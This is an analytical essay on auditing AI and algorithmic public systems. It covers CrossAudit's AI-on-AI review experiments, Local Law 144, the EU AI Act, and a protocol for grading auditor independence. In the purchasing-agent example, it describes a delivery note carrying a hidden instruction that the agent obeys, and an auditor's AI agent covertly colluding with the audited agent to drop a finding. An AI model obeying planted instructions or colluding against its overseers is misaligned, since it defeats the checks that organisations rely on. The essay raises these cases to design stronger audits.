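The Netherlands Court of Audit has used AI in an audit of energy subsidies. Dutch law obliges about 107,500 businesses and institutions to take every energy-saving measure that pays for itself within five years. The government also spends about €1.2 billion a year on grants and tax breaks for saving energy. The auditors wanted to know how much of that money went to measures the recipients had to take anyway. The audit report, *Energy-saving obligation in combination with financial incentives* (2026), concludes that four of the 17 schemes definitely overlapped with the obligation and another four may have.

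The audit team "relied heavily on AI" to analyse the data and map the overlap, according to Ligthart, Lampers and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI and Data Analysis in a Performance Audit*. The full Dutch report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Energiebesparing stimuleren of verplichten?*, sets out the calculation in an appendix:

1. For each scheme and year, the auditors added up the money promised for measures that were also on the official list of obligatory ones. This gave the maximum overlap, which was €51.4 million in 2023.
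2. They kept only the recipients whose registration numbers and addresses appeared in reports that obliged businesses must file. This gave the minimum, which was €9.6 million in 2023.

The range is wide because records are missing. Only 44 per cent of the obliged businesses had filed their reports in 2023, and the responsible minister did not know who the others were. The records of one scheme, for sports facilities, did not show whether an insulation grant had paid for cavity walls, which are on the obligatory list, or for floors, which are not, so the auditors counted all the insulation money towards the maximum. AI can help an auditor read every grant in the file, but it can't recover unrecorded details such as which type of insulation a grant paid for.

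The maximum also covers only the four schemes with usable figures. It leaves out a €189 million sports grant that the ministry pays through municipalities, because the ministry considered the application data unreliable.

The auditors did the rest of the work themselves. They held about 30 interviews, decided how to treat doubtful grants, and judged the overlap inefficient because ministers had no evidence that it saved more energy. The appendix describes the matching but doesn't mention AI. Readers can follow the calculations but can't tell which matches a model proposed or whether a person checked them.

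### How CrossAudit reaches a verdict

Auditors who rely on such a tool need to know two error rates. Recall is the share of real faults that the tool flags, and the false-flag rate is the share of sound items that it flags by mistake. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured both for CrossAudit, a system in which one AI model checks what another has written. It works as follows:

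1. The writing model saves its files in an archive that identifies every version.
2. Fixed code checks that version. In the setting for scientific work, for instance, every number in a report must name the file and passage it came from, and the code confirms that the number is there.
3. An auditing model from a different vendor (the company that makes a model) reads the same version, along with a rulebook. It lists its findings and grades each as blocking or advisory.
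4. Code computes the verdict. A failed fixed check blocks the work, whatever the model says. If only the model objects, the system either blocks the work or refers it to a person, depending on the project's settings.
5. Blocked work goes back to the writing model, by default for up to three rounds of revision. Work that passes gets a receipt.

The receipt identifies the version of the work, the version of the rulebook and a digest of all the findings, with a note of whether code or a model produced each finding. Anyone with the stored evidence can recompute the digest, so an operator can't delete an awkward finding and keep the old receipt without being detected. As with the grant agency's log, someone outside needs a copy in case the operator replaces both the findings and the receipt. Recomputing the digest doesn't repeat the model's reading, which might come out differently a second time,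 or show that a finding was right.

The vendor rule depends on what the user declares. CrossAudit will not run if its settings name the same vendor for both roles. If the user doesn't name the writing model's vendor, the receipt records that the system could not assert independence. The system would presumably accept a false name.

### What eight readings caught

Dong's main experiment used 540 small programming problems, each with some tests visible to the writing model and others hidden from it. The model solved each problem twice. Solutions that passed the visible tests counted as correct if they also passed the hidden ones and as defective if they did not. This produced 110 defective programs and 910 correct ones, and Dong drew 150 of the correct ones at random. The auditing model read each program eight times without access to the hidden tests, and a blocking finding in any reading counted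 as a flag.

A single reading caught 10.7 per cent of the defective programs on average. Eight readings caught 33 of the 110 defective programs (30.0 per cent) and flagged 24 of the 150 correct ones (16.0 per cent). More readings raise both rates because each is another chance to flag a program. The eighth reading still raised recall by 1.9 percentage points, so further readings would probably have caught more defective programs.

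If these rates held for all 1,020 programs that had passed the visible tests, eight readings would flag 33 defective programs and about 146 correct ones, so fewer than one in five flagged programs would be defective. Of the 841 or so programs without a flag, 77 would be defective. A clean result would therefore lower the chance of a hidden fault only from 10.8 to 9.2 per cent.

Dong's auditing model missed 77 of the 110 defective programs in eight attempts. By contrast, *AI auditing AI*, a Route Fifty commentary by the public administration scholar Alan Shark, argues that AI auditors, unlike people, don't get tired or overlook details.

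Other arrangements gave very different results on the same programs:

| Arrangement | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard auditing model, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| The same, with one sentence added to the rulebook | 60.9% | 36.7% |
| Three models together, 20 readings | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, four readings | 32.7% | 10.7% |

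The added sentence, which told the model to find what the visible tests did not cover, doubled recall and more than doubled false flags. A buyer would learn very little from a supplier that advertised the 60.9 per cent for recall without the 36.7 per cent for false flags.

A tool may also flag a defective program without identifying its fault. In one reading for which Dong kept the text of the findings, the model flagged nine defective programs but described the actual fault in only five to seven. Some flags on programs counted as correct may be justified, since a faulty program can pass incomplete tests. Dong tried to test 20 such flags with the inputs they named. Two programs gave a different answer from the reference solution, nine gave the same answer, and nine flags provided no usable input.

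Three auditing models missed 57 of the 110 defective programs in all 20 of their readings. Two AI models that classified the missed programs agreed that for 44 of them, the written task did not determine the result that the hidden tests expected. A benefits rule has the same problem if it requires rounding to the nearest euro but doesn't specify how to round exactly 50 cents. An auditor can't call a program wrong for rounding up or down until somebody settles the rule.

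In a further test on scientific code, the auditing model's results depended on how the task was described. Each program solved one step of a research problem. When the instructions presented the whole problem as the task, the model flagged 87.7 per cent of the defective programs and 68.7 per cent of the correct ones. After Dong reworded the instructions to focus on the single step, the figures for the same programs fell to 72.8 and 36.0 per cent. Some of the earlier objections had been that one step did not solve the whole problem.

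### Why the vendor comparison is inconclusive

CrossAudit's vendor rule rests on the premise that a model has an interest in its own vendor's work, and Shark adds that similar models may share blind spots. Dong's figures seem at first to support the rule. A stronger model from the writing model's own vendor flagged only four of the 110 defective programs in eight readings, while the standard auditing model, from another vendor, flagged 33.

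But the two models differed in more than their vendor. The same-vendor model graded fewer of its findings as blocking, and counting only those, it flagged just 3.3 per cent of the correct programs. When Dong counted findings of every grade, the result reversed. The same-vendor model then flagged 59.1 per cent of the defective programs, against 34.5 per cent for the other model, and 34.0 per cent of the correct programs, against 19.3 per cent.

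The same-vendor model ran at temperature zero, which makes a model give nearly the same answer each time, but the standard model did not accept that setting. Seven further readings therefore added only 3.0 points to the same-vendor model's recall, compared with 19.3 for the standard model. The gap between them widened from 10.1 points after one reading to 26.4 after eight.

Dong's experiment can't separate the effects of vendor, model and settings, so it doesn't show that an auditing model from another vendor catches more. An audit office may still want one to keep the roles separate.

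### Numbers that agree and are wrong

Dong's second study tested traceability. He built a small package around each of 74 correct scientific programs, with a log of the program's run, a results file and a short report that cited its sources. He then made a faulty copy of each package. In 49 copies, the report, results file and log contradicted one another or the run that produced them. In the other 25, he wrote the same wrong number into all three.

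The check that every number traces to its source flagged all 49 inconsistent packages and none of the clean originals, but it missed all 25 consistent packages because it only compares records with each other. If the program's true output is 1 and somebody has written 1,000 in the log, the results file and the report, then the report matches the file and the file matches the log. The check doesn't compare any of these records with the program itself, so it can't detect the error.

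Traceability leads back only to the first record. To test whether that record is accurate, an auditor needs evidence that doesn't come from it. Robodebt's averaged incomes would have passed a traceability check because they traced correctly to the tax office's totals, but payslips would have exposed the errors.

The auditing model flagged 23 of the 25 consistent falsehoods, and 21 of those findings were sound. It could work out the answers itself because it had the program and the inputs. In one case, it calculated that a measure of the difference between two probability distributions should be 1, not the 1,000 given in the report. An auditor with only the report and the log could not have done this calculation.

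The model also flagged 12 of the 74 clean packages. Dong read these flags and judged eight correct, because his own packages contained mistakes he had not noticed, such as a wrong unit. The other four were the model's errors.

The simplest remedy was to rerun each program and compare the result with the report. This caught 70 of the 74 faulty packages and missed four in which the change to a number close to zero fell within the comparison's tolerance. Where an auditor can rerun the calculation, the result is better evidence than a model's opinion, although rerunning would repeat any error in the program itself.

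In one of Dong's smaller studies, a mix-up between two data fields caused the auditing models to read the wrong program 384 times. The automated safeguards missed the error because they checked that the program was the same under every condition of the experiment, which it was. The AI agent running the study noticed only when it read an example and saw the program give a right answer where it was supposed to give a wrong one.

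### Faults in the data

In the third study, Dong put faults into 140 small tables of scientific data and left another 140 clean. A fixed validator, written from the description of each table, flagged 92 of the faulty tables and no clean ones. The auditing model flagged 65 faulty tables and four clean ones. Together they found 112 of the faulty tables.

The model helped most with values that were possible on their own but inconsistent with the values around them. In one table, it flagged an average radius of 1.6 as impossible for three atoms whose radii differed by 135 picometres; someone had converted the average to another unit. A council's data would have the same fault if some employers reported monthly income and others annual income in the same column.

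Neither method found any of the 20 tables in which Dong had shuffled the outcomes among some of the rows. Each value was plausible but belonged to a different row. In a benefits file, this would be a caseworker's finding of error attached to the wrong household, and an auditor would have to check the original case papers to detect it. The model also missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows, while the validator caught them all.

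### What the experiments leave untested

Dong tested code, reported results and scientific data, not government systems. The typical programming task had a 41-word description and a six-line solution, while a benefits system is far longer and depends on law, old data and caseworkers. A model might spot a fault like the swapped formulas in the Dutch probation service's software if it had both the code and the published article, but an inspector can't tell from these recall figures how often it would. One model wrote all the programs, and Dong inserted the faults in the results and data studies himself, so real errors may be harder or easier to find.

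The roles in the research overlapped too. Claude, an AI agent made by Anthropic, designed, ran and wrote up the studies under Dong's direction, and a smaller Claude model wrote the programs. GPT-6 Astra reviewed every report and was also one of the auditing models under comparison, so Dong treats its ranking as self-assessment. No person classified any of the cases. The main counts are less vulnerable to this problem because the hidden tests determined which programs were defective. Dong intends to release the records with a later version of the paper, and until then outsiders can't recompute the figures.

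### Whether audit firms measure the effect

Few users of automated audit tools seem to have even such limited figures. The FRC asked the six largest UK audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) how they approve and monitor these tools. None formally monitored how the tools affected audit quality. The firms generally counted how many teams used the more common tools, often to manage licences. Such counts measure how widely a tool is used, not whether it finds more errors.

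All six firms tested tools before releasing them, for example by comparing a tool's output with the expected result. But only two stated a tool's limitations in its approval form, while the others relied on training material to explain them. The firms acknowledged that their procedures might not cover the added risks of AI, and planned to change them. The FRC urged them to do so soon, since some tools with AI were already in use.

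The firms' answers date from 2024, and their procedures may well have improved since. The FRC relied mainly on those answers, meetings and the firms' documents, and looked at only a small sample of tools. The firms' admission is still fairly credible, as are the failures that Dutch organisations reported in the Court of Audit's survey. The review covered private firms that audit companies, so we can't tell from it whether public audit offices do any better.

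An office could measure a tool's accuracy without waiting for a regulator. It could copy 1,000 old case files, have someone outside the audit team insert one known error into each of 100 copies, and run the tool on all 1,000. If the tool flagged 70 of the altered files and 45 of the other 900, the office could report a recall of 70 per cent and a false-flag rate of up to 5 per cent. Staff would need to read the 45 files, as Dong did with his clean packages, because some might contain genuine errors that the original auditors had missed.

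## Rules in New York City and the European Union on who may audit

An audit office can decide how carefully to test its tools, but a law or contract usually determines who the auditor is. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to get an outside audit of some of their hiring software. It mainly governs private employers, but since 2023 it has been a test of how well audits work when the auditee pays an outside auditor. The European Union's AI Act covers many public systems and lets builders check most of them themselves.

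### What Local Law 144 requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends people for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if:

- an independent auditor has completed a bias audit of it within the past year
- the employer has published a summary of the results on its website
- candidates who live in the city have had at least ten business days' notice

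The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

The audit centres on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52 per cent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44 per cent), so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The auditor repeats the calculation for sex and for combinations of sex and race.

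Anyone can recalculate these ratios from the published counts, but outsiders cannot check the counts. In the city's example, the vendor collects data from several employers and passes them to the auditor, who leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race. If 100 of them were Black applicants and the tool had rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would fall to 35 per cent and the ratio to 0.67. The published summary must give the number of people left out, so a careful reader would at least know that they are missing from the counts.

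The rules leave most other decisions to the auditor. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), they do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect, how to interpret it, or whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. The law also sets no pass mark, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, confirms that employers do not have to act on the results. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it might well be breaking anti-discrimination laws.

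### Who counts as independent, and who is covered

New York City's rules disqualify an auditor who has helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or who has a significant financial interest in either. The audit fee apparently does not count as such an interest, since otherwise no paid auditor could qualify. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. A vendor may commission the audit of its own tool and coordinate the data collection, and many of its customers can then rely on the same report. Because the audit must be repeated every year, an auditor who reports an unwelcome ratio may lose a regular client.

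Employers decide whether the law applies to them. Under New York City's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose a company ranks candidates by giving 40 per cent of the weight to a software score, 40 per cent to an interview and 20 per cent to qualifications. The company needs no audit because the score does not outweigh the interview, but it would need one if it moved one percentage point from the interview to the score.

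*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that companies published only 19 audits linked to the law in its first six months. When an employer has published no audit, a candidate cannot tell whether the employer uses no automated hiring tool, uses one outside the law's definition, or is breaking the law.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, is one of the fuller summaries. It was written for DCI, a consulting firm that sells help with these bias audits. The state auditors interviewed officials from three city bodies, read the department's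 procedures, made test calls to the city's hotline and reassessed 32 companies that the department had already reviewed.

The department had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These cases concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the publication of results. The figure counts possible violations, not companies, and nobody has yet established that each one broke the law. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, although it admitted that it had little technical expertise.

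The sample probably left out the worst offenders. Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had identified the 32 companies from the bias audits those companies had published, so the sample excluded any employer that used a tool and published no audit.

The department relied mostly on complaints to find such employers, and it received very few. Candidates are supposed to complain through 311, the city's general hotline. When the state auditors tested the hotline, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. A rejected candidate is also unlikely to complain about a tool that the employer never disclosed.

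The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complaints, advice from the technology office, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to research why complaints are so rare, to look for violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the state auditors had found. The point about resources is fair, but the lack of evidence means little because most of the test calls were misrouted and the department seldom looked for violations in other ways.

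New York City also still relied on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, and some risk assessments were voluntary, according to a separate follow-up by the Comptroller that City & State (2026) covered in August 2026. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from Local Law 144 but requires employers to give notice without having to commission a bias audit, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

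### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" uses. In government, these include deciding who is eligible for benefits, estimating whether a suspect will reoffend and examining asylum applications. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so a fixed rule like Robodebt's averaging would probably fall outside it.

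None of these duties binds a public body yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone high-risk systems must now comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists migration and access to essential services among the postponed uses, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) adds law enforcement. AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The 2024 text gave older systems that public authorities already had until 2 August 2030, unless their design changed significantly in the meantime.

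Under Article 43, the builder (the "provider" in the Act) must show before launch that a high-risk system meets the requirements. For benefits, policing and migration systems, it normally does this by internal control:

1. The builder checks that its own quality management system complies with the Act.
2. It compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements.
3. It checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system match that documentation.
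4. It signs a declaration of conformity.

No outsider takes part. If a council builds its own benefits score, the council signs.

Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the exception. Their builders may need a certificate from a notified body, which is an organisation that a member state has authorised to certify products, but a builder that fully applies the EU's harmonised standards can choose internal control instead. If a biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs a certificate, a public regulator issues it instead of a notified body. The regulator must be the data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. This is the strongest separation of roles in the Act, but it applies only to biometric systems, so a police force's crime forecasts or an asylum office's risk score would go through internal control.

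Internal control could miss an error like the one in the Dutch probation service's OxRec tool. If OxRec counted as high-risk AI, the service would probably be the provider of the version it programmed, and it would check its own documents against the Act's requirements. Those documents correctly described a published formula, but the code contained swapped formulas, which the service did not notice because it had not tested the code well enough.

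In the Act's preamble, the EU's lawmakers explain that outside certification should be limited at first because existing certifiers' experience is in product safety. The Commission may later extend it to other high-risk uses after considering whether notified bodies have the capacity.

### Logs, registration and regulators' access

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lives. The Act specifies the minimum contents of the log only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, the log must help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation, a less exact requirement than the Australian list of items to record for each decision. Builders and operators must keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a benefits office deleted its logs as soon as the Act allowed, a claimant who lost a payment in January could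 find in August that the record of her score was gone, unless another law required the office to keep it. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) point out in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that the logs also need not be tamper-evident, unlike those proposed for grant scoring.

Article 49 goes further than the Dutch algorithm register, which is not legally required. Builders must enter most high-risk systems in an EU database before launch, and public bodies must register that they use them. Law enforcement and migration systems go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. The entries are self-reported, and a builder can avoid the high-risk category by concluding that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. It must document that conclusion, and it cannot use this exemption for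 a system that profiles people. As in the Dutch survey and under Local Law 144, the organisation that gains most from a lower category is the first to judge which category applies.

Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the Act, get much better evidence. Article 74 requires builders to give them full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data they need for their tasks. They can also demand source code if they need it to judge whether the system complies and have either exhausted checks based on the documents and data or found them insufficient.

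That order of steps protects trade secrets, but it could delay discovery of a programming error like OxRec's, because a regulator convinced by the documents would have no reason to ask for the code.

Article 77 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, obtain any documentation the Act requires if they need it for their work. In November 2025 the Commission proposed routing these requests through the market surveillance authority. Either way, the documents come from the system's builder or operator. The bodies' more valuable power is to ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system when the documents do not settle whether someone's rights were infringed. An equality commission that suspected a benefits score of penalising disabled claimants could get a test without having its own data scientists, but it would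 depend on the authority to run it.

The Act therefore puts most independent checks after launch. This can work if regulators have enough staff and use their powers without waiting for complaints. New York's experience is a warning, because its department could also have investigated on its own initiative but rarely did.

### A certification standard and the UK's toolkit

ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 international standard, sets requirements for the organisations that audit and certify AI management systems. A certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI, so a council could hold one and still use a poor benefits score. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the standard deals with the certifier's impartiality. It does not address whether the certifier relies on the same AI model as the auditee, or whether the auditee could have altered the evidence.

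The UK government published its own guidance, the *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, for public-sector project teams on 8 September 2026. Teams identify the risks of their own system, score each from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and multiply the two to get a risk score. Two of the toolkit's suggested treatments call for testing by people "independent from the AI project team", one to find ways the system could fail and the other to counter groupthink and the reluctance to abandon a project after spending money on it.

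These suggestions are sensible, but they are optional and do not define "independent" further. Suppose a team rates the risk of unfair treatment of claimants at 4 for likelihood (a 50 to 80 per cent chance) and 4 for impact, for a score of 16. It then asks colleagues from another team to run some tests and lowers the likelihood to 2, so the score falls to 8. The workbook would show that independent testing halved the risk score, but a reader could not tell whether those colleagues report to the same director or whether the project team picked the test cases.

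The toolkit is meant to help teams manage risk, so it would be unfair to judge it as an audit scheme. But a minister or parliamentary committee could later treat a completed workbook as an independent check, as the Australian government did with the Ombudsman's report on Robodebt.

### Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the auditor

The table compares these regimes. Public audit offices, such as the Netherlands Court of Audit, offer a contrast because the state funds them and the auditee cannot remove them.

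| Regime | Who examines | Who appoints and pays | Who can end the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Outside auditor | Employer or vendor | Employer or vendor, by hiring someone else next year |
| AI Act, internal control | The builder's own staff | Builder | Builder |
| AI Act, outside certification | Notified body | Builder | Builder, by choosing another body for its next system; the state, by withdrawing the body's authorisation |
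| AI Act, certification of biometric systems for police and migration | Data protection authority or equivalent | State | State, but only on narrow legal grounds such as serious misconduct |
| Certification under ISO/IEC 42006 | Certification body | The organisation seeking the certificate | That organisation, by choosing another certifier |
| UK toolkit | The project's own risk team | The public body | The public body |

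The examiner is independent of the auditee on all three counts only in the fourth row. Even there, the state both employs the police and funds the regulator, so the legal protection against dismissal matters.

A comparable protection would now be hard to create inside the US executive branch. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes how the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended Congress's ability to shield the heads of expert agencies from presidential removal. Congress could still assign the audits to the GAO, which is part of the legislative branch.

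### Safeguards against capture, and what they cost

An auditor can depend on a client without being dishonest. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may lean towards the client consciously or unconsciously. Making the fee independent of the result does not remove the problem, because the auditor may still expect future work to depend on it. The paper is about companies that build the most advanced AI, and its writers include staff of organisations that evaluate AI and would gain from more demand for audits. They recommend that:

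- auditors disclose their financial ties to the auditee
- people wait for a cooling-off period when they move between auditing and the companies under audit
- audit firms keep their audits separate from consultancy
- standard contract terms stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor

The third rule would have helped in the Robodebt case, where DHS gave PwC a second contract, to help with implementation, before PwC had finished its "independent review". The AI Act already partly bars shopping around for an assessor. A builder that applies to a notified body must declare that it has not made the same application to another, and notified bodies must tell each other about refusals. Local Law 144 has no similar rule, so a vendor could commission two audits and publish the better one.

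Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt, and auditors of US companies already practise it. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), registered audit firms must describe in writing, before each engagement and every year, any relationships that might reasonably bear on their independence. An auditor of a city's benefits-scoring system could publish a similar one-page statement.

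The other safeguards have greater drawbacks. According to the same paper, rotating evaluators reduces continuity because each newcomer has to learn the auditee's systems, and cooling-off periods limit people's careers and make recruitment harder. A ban on anyone with past ties to an AI developer would exclude much of a small pool of evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI. They suggest that someone who recently left an AI company could do narrow technical work on an audit without leading it. They also mention capping the share of an audit firm's income that comes from one client; other fields set the cap at 10 or 15 per cent. A firm with clients of equal size would need at least seven of them to stay below 15 per cent, which would be difficult in a market with few customers.

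The shortage is a weaker excuse with the simpler systems many governments use, such as Robodebt's averaging or OxRec's formulas. A public body can find people to check those without recruiting from AI companies, as the Dutch justice inspectors showed in their first investigation of algorithms. The argument is stronger for agents built on large language models, which few outsiders know how to test.

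Another solution is to change who pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, funds run by regulators and an industry levy among the alternatives, but they recommend none yet because there is little evidence on how well they work. For public bodies, the change could be fairly simple. If 12 councils used benefits scores and each paid €25,000 a year into a common fund, the national audit office could spend the €300,000 on auditors it chose. An auditor who criticised one council would then not risk losing a contract with it. The councils would pay no more than if each had hired its own auditor for €25,000, but they could not choose their auditors, and the audit office would have to manage the contracts.

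Who pays for an audit will matter more if audits begin to bring legal advantages. Caputo proposes that US courts defer to federal agencies that have audited their AI tools to set standards. Agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact, so the courts could hardly examine every system. But an agency that could defend a decision with a favourable audit would have a stronger reason to choose a lenient auditor.

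## A purchasing agent audited at different levels of independence

An auditor with no financial tie to the auditee can still use the same AI model as the system under audit, or rely on logs that the operator can rewrite. In September 2026, the researchers Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed a protocol that grades an audit on financial ties, shared models and whether the operator can rewrite the logs. Their example is an AI agent that checks an organisation's purchases. They calculated how well different audits of the agent would perform from values they had chosen, without running the audits.

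The agent does what accountants call a three-way match. It compares each purchase order with the supplier's invoice and the record of goods received, flags any mismatch as an exception and drafts findings. Suppose a school authority orders 60 laptops at €800 each. If 60 arrive and the supplier invoices €48,000, the agent lets the invoice through without asking anyone.

Ghanem and Al-Bander consider four faults, which might look like this in the laptop case:

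- A hidden instruction: the supplier sends 60 laptops of a cheaper model, and its delivery note contains text telling the agent to treat them as equivalent. The agent obeys and raises no exception.
- An altered invoice: the €48,000 invoice arrives a second time with a different bank account, and the agent accepts it.
- A rewritten log: the agent flags the cheaper laptops, but an employee later deletes the exception from the log.
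- Collusion: the auditor uses an AI agent too, and the two agents covertly coordinate to leave out a finding.

### Three scales from 0 to 3

The table shows the three scales. The provider is the company whose service the agent runs on, and guardrails are filters on a model's inputs and outputs.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What auditor and agent share | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
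|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting | The agent, which writes its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, guardrails or hosting, with a different version of the model | The operator or the provider, who keep the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, by inventing a record before signing it |
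| 3 | An auditor whom a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No trained component: the auditor combines several vendors' models with fixed code that anyone can rerun | Only someone who defeats the security of the hardware |

An auditor following the protocol takes seven steps:

1. List the agent's tools, passwords and permissions, and the systems it acts on.
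2. Establish who deploys, pays, hosts and can instruct the agent and the auditor. This gives the control grade.
3. Compare the models, tools and guardrails on both sides. This gives the components grade.
4. Grade every record that the opinion depends on. The weakest one sets the evidence grade.
5. Attack the agent with test cases, using a model that differs from the agent's.
6. Have a named person, who can also refuse, sign the opinion.
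7. Publish the three grades with the opinion.

In step 3, if either side refuses to disclose its model, the components grade cannot exceed 1. The auditor also has to check what is actually running. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a guardrail package that ran with most of its rules missing and gave no warning, so its name and version number would have misled an auditor. The same steps apply when the auditor is an AI agent and the auditee is an ordinary office. A model that audits invoices drafted by a model of its own family gets a 0 for components.

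### Why the lowest grade counts

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because somebody who wants an undeserved clean opinion needs only one weakness. An auditor under the operator's control may keep quiet about a fault, an auditor that runs the agent's model may miss what the agent missed, and altered logs can mislead any auditor. A regulator's auditor (3) that runs the agent's own model (0) and relies on the agent's account of itself (0) therefore gets 0 overall. Averaging the three grades would give 1, the same as an audit graded 1 on every scale.

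Computer security already uses the same rule. Under NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, laboratories test encryption products for the US government and rate each one from 1 to 4 in several areas. The product's overall rating is the lowest of these.

When applied to audits, the rule assumes without support that a 2 on one scale is as hard to defeat as a 2 on another. The scales are ordinal, so they rank audits but don't measure how far apart they are. Splitting one level of the control scale into two would change some audits' overall grades even though the audits themselves had not changed.

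### When two reviewers miss the same fault

The components scale depends on how often the auditor misses the faults that the agent missed. Let each of them miss a fault with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (they always miss the same ones). Then:

chance that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Suppose the agent and the auditor each miss 10 per cent of 1,000 faulty purchases (p = 0.10). If their misses are independent, the auditor catches 90 of the 100 that the agent misses. If their misses are correlated with ρ = 0.44, both miss 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09, or about 5 per cent, of the 1,000 purchases, so the auditor catches only about 50 of the agent's 100 misses. The auditor is equally accurate overall in both cases.

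Adding more auditors of the same kind helps less than one might expect. For n reviewers whose errors all have the same correlation, a formula from survey sampling gives the number of independent opinions they are worth:

effective opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Nine reviewers at ρ = 0.44 are equivalent to 9 / 4.52, or about two, independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers could never raise that number above 1 / 0.44, or about 2.3.

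Ghanem and Al-Bander worked out the 0.44 from an experiment on AI judges, models that assess texts. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The measured correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent opinions. In a separate task, choosing the better of two replies, the correlation was 0.44 and the judges were worth 1.99 opinions. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent.

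Newer and better models can provide even fewer independent opinions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, so these models from three vendors counted as only 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from small models with downloadable weights counted as about 3.5. A panel with more effective opinions adds more independent information but is not necessarily more accurate. On the same 400 test pairs, the majority vote of the three strong models was right 93 per cent of the time, and that of the ten weaker judges 60 per cent.

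### Whether shared components are the cause

These experiments support the arithmetic better than they support the components scale. The scale gives an auditor credit for using another vendor's model, but in Kohli's panel pairs of models from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different vendors. Hossain and colleagues also found little difference among strong models, with correlations of 0.42 across vendors and 0.40 within Google's Gemini family. The correlation between a strong model and a weak one was only 0.07. Ability seems to matter more than vendor, probably because strong models fail mainly on the hardest cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander themselves cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often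 than expected by chance, although they shared no code.

The evidence against using the very same model is stronger. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models that checked answers to questions about medical images. Each accepted its own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, although it was not told which model had written them.

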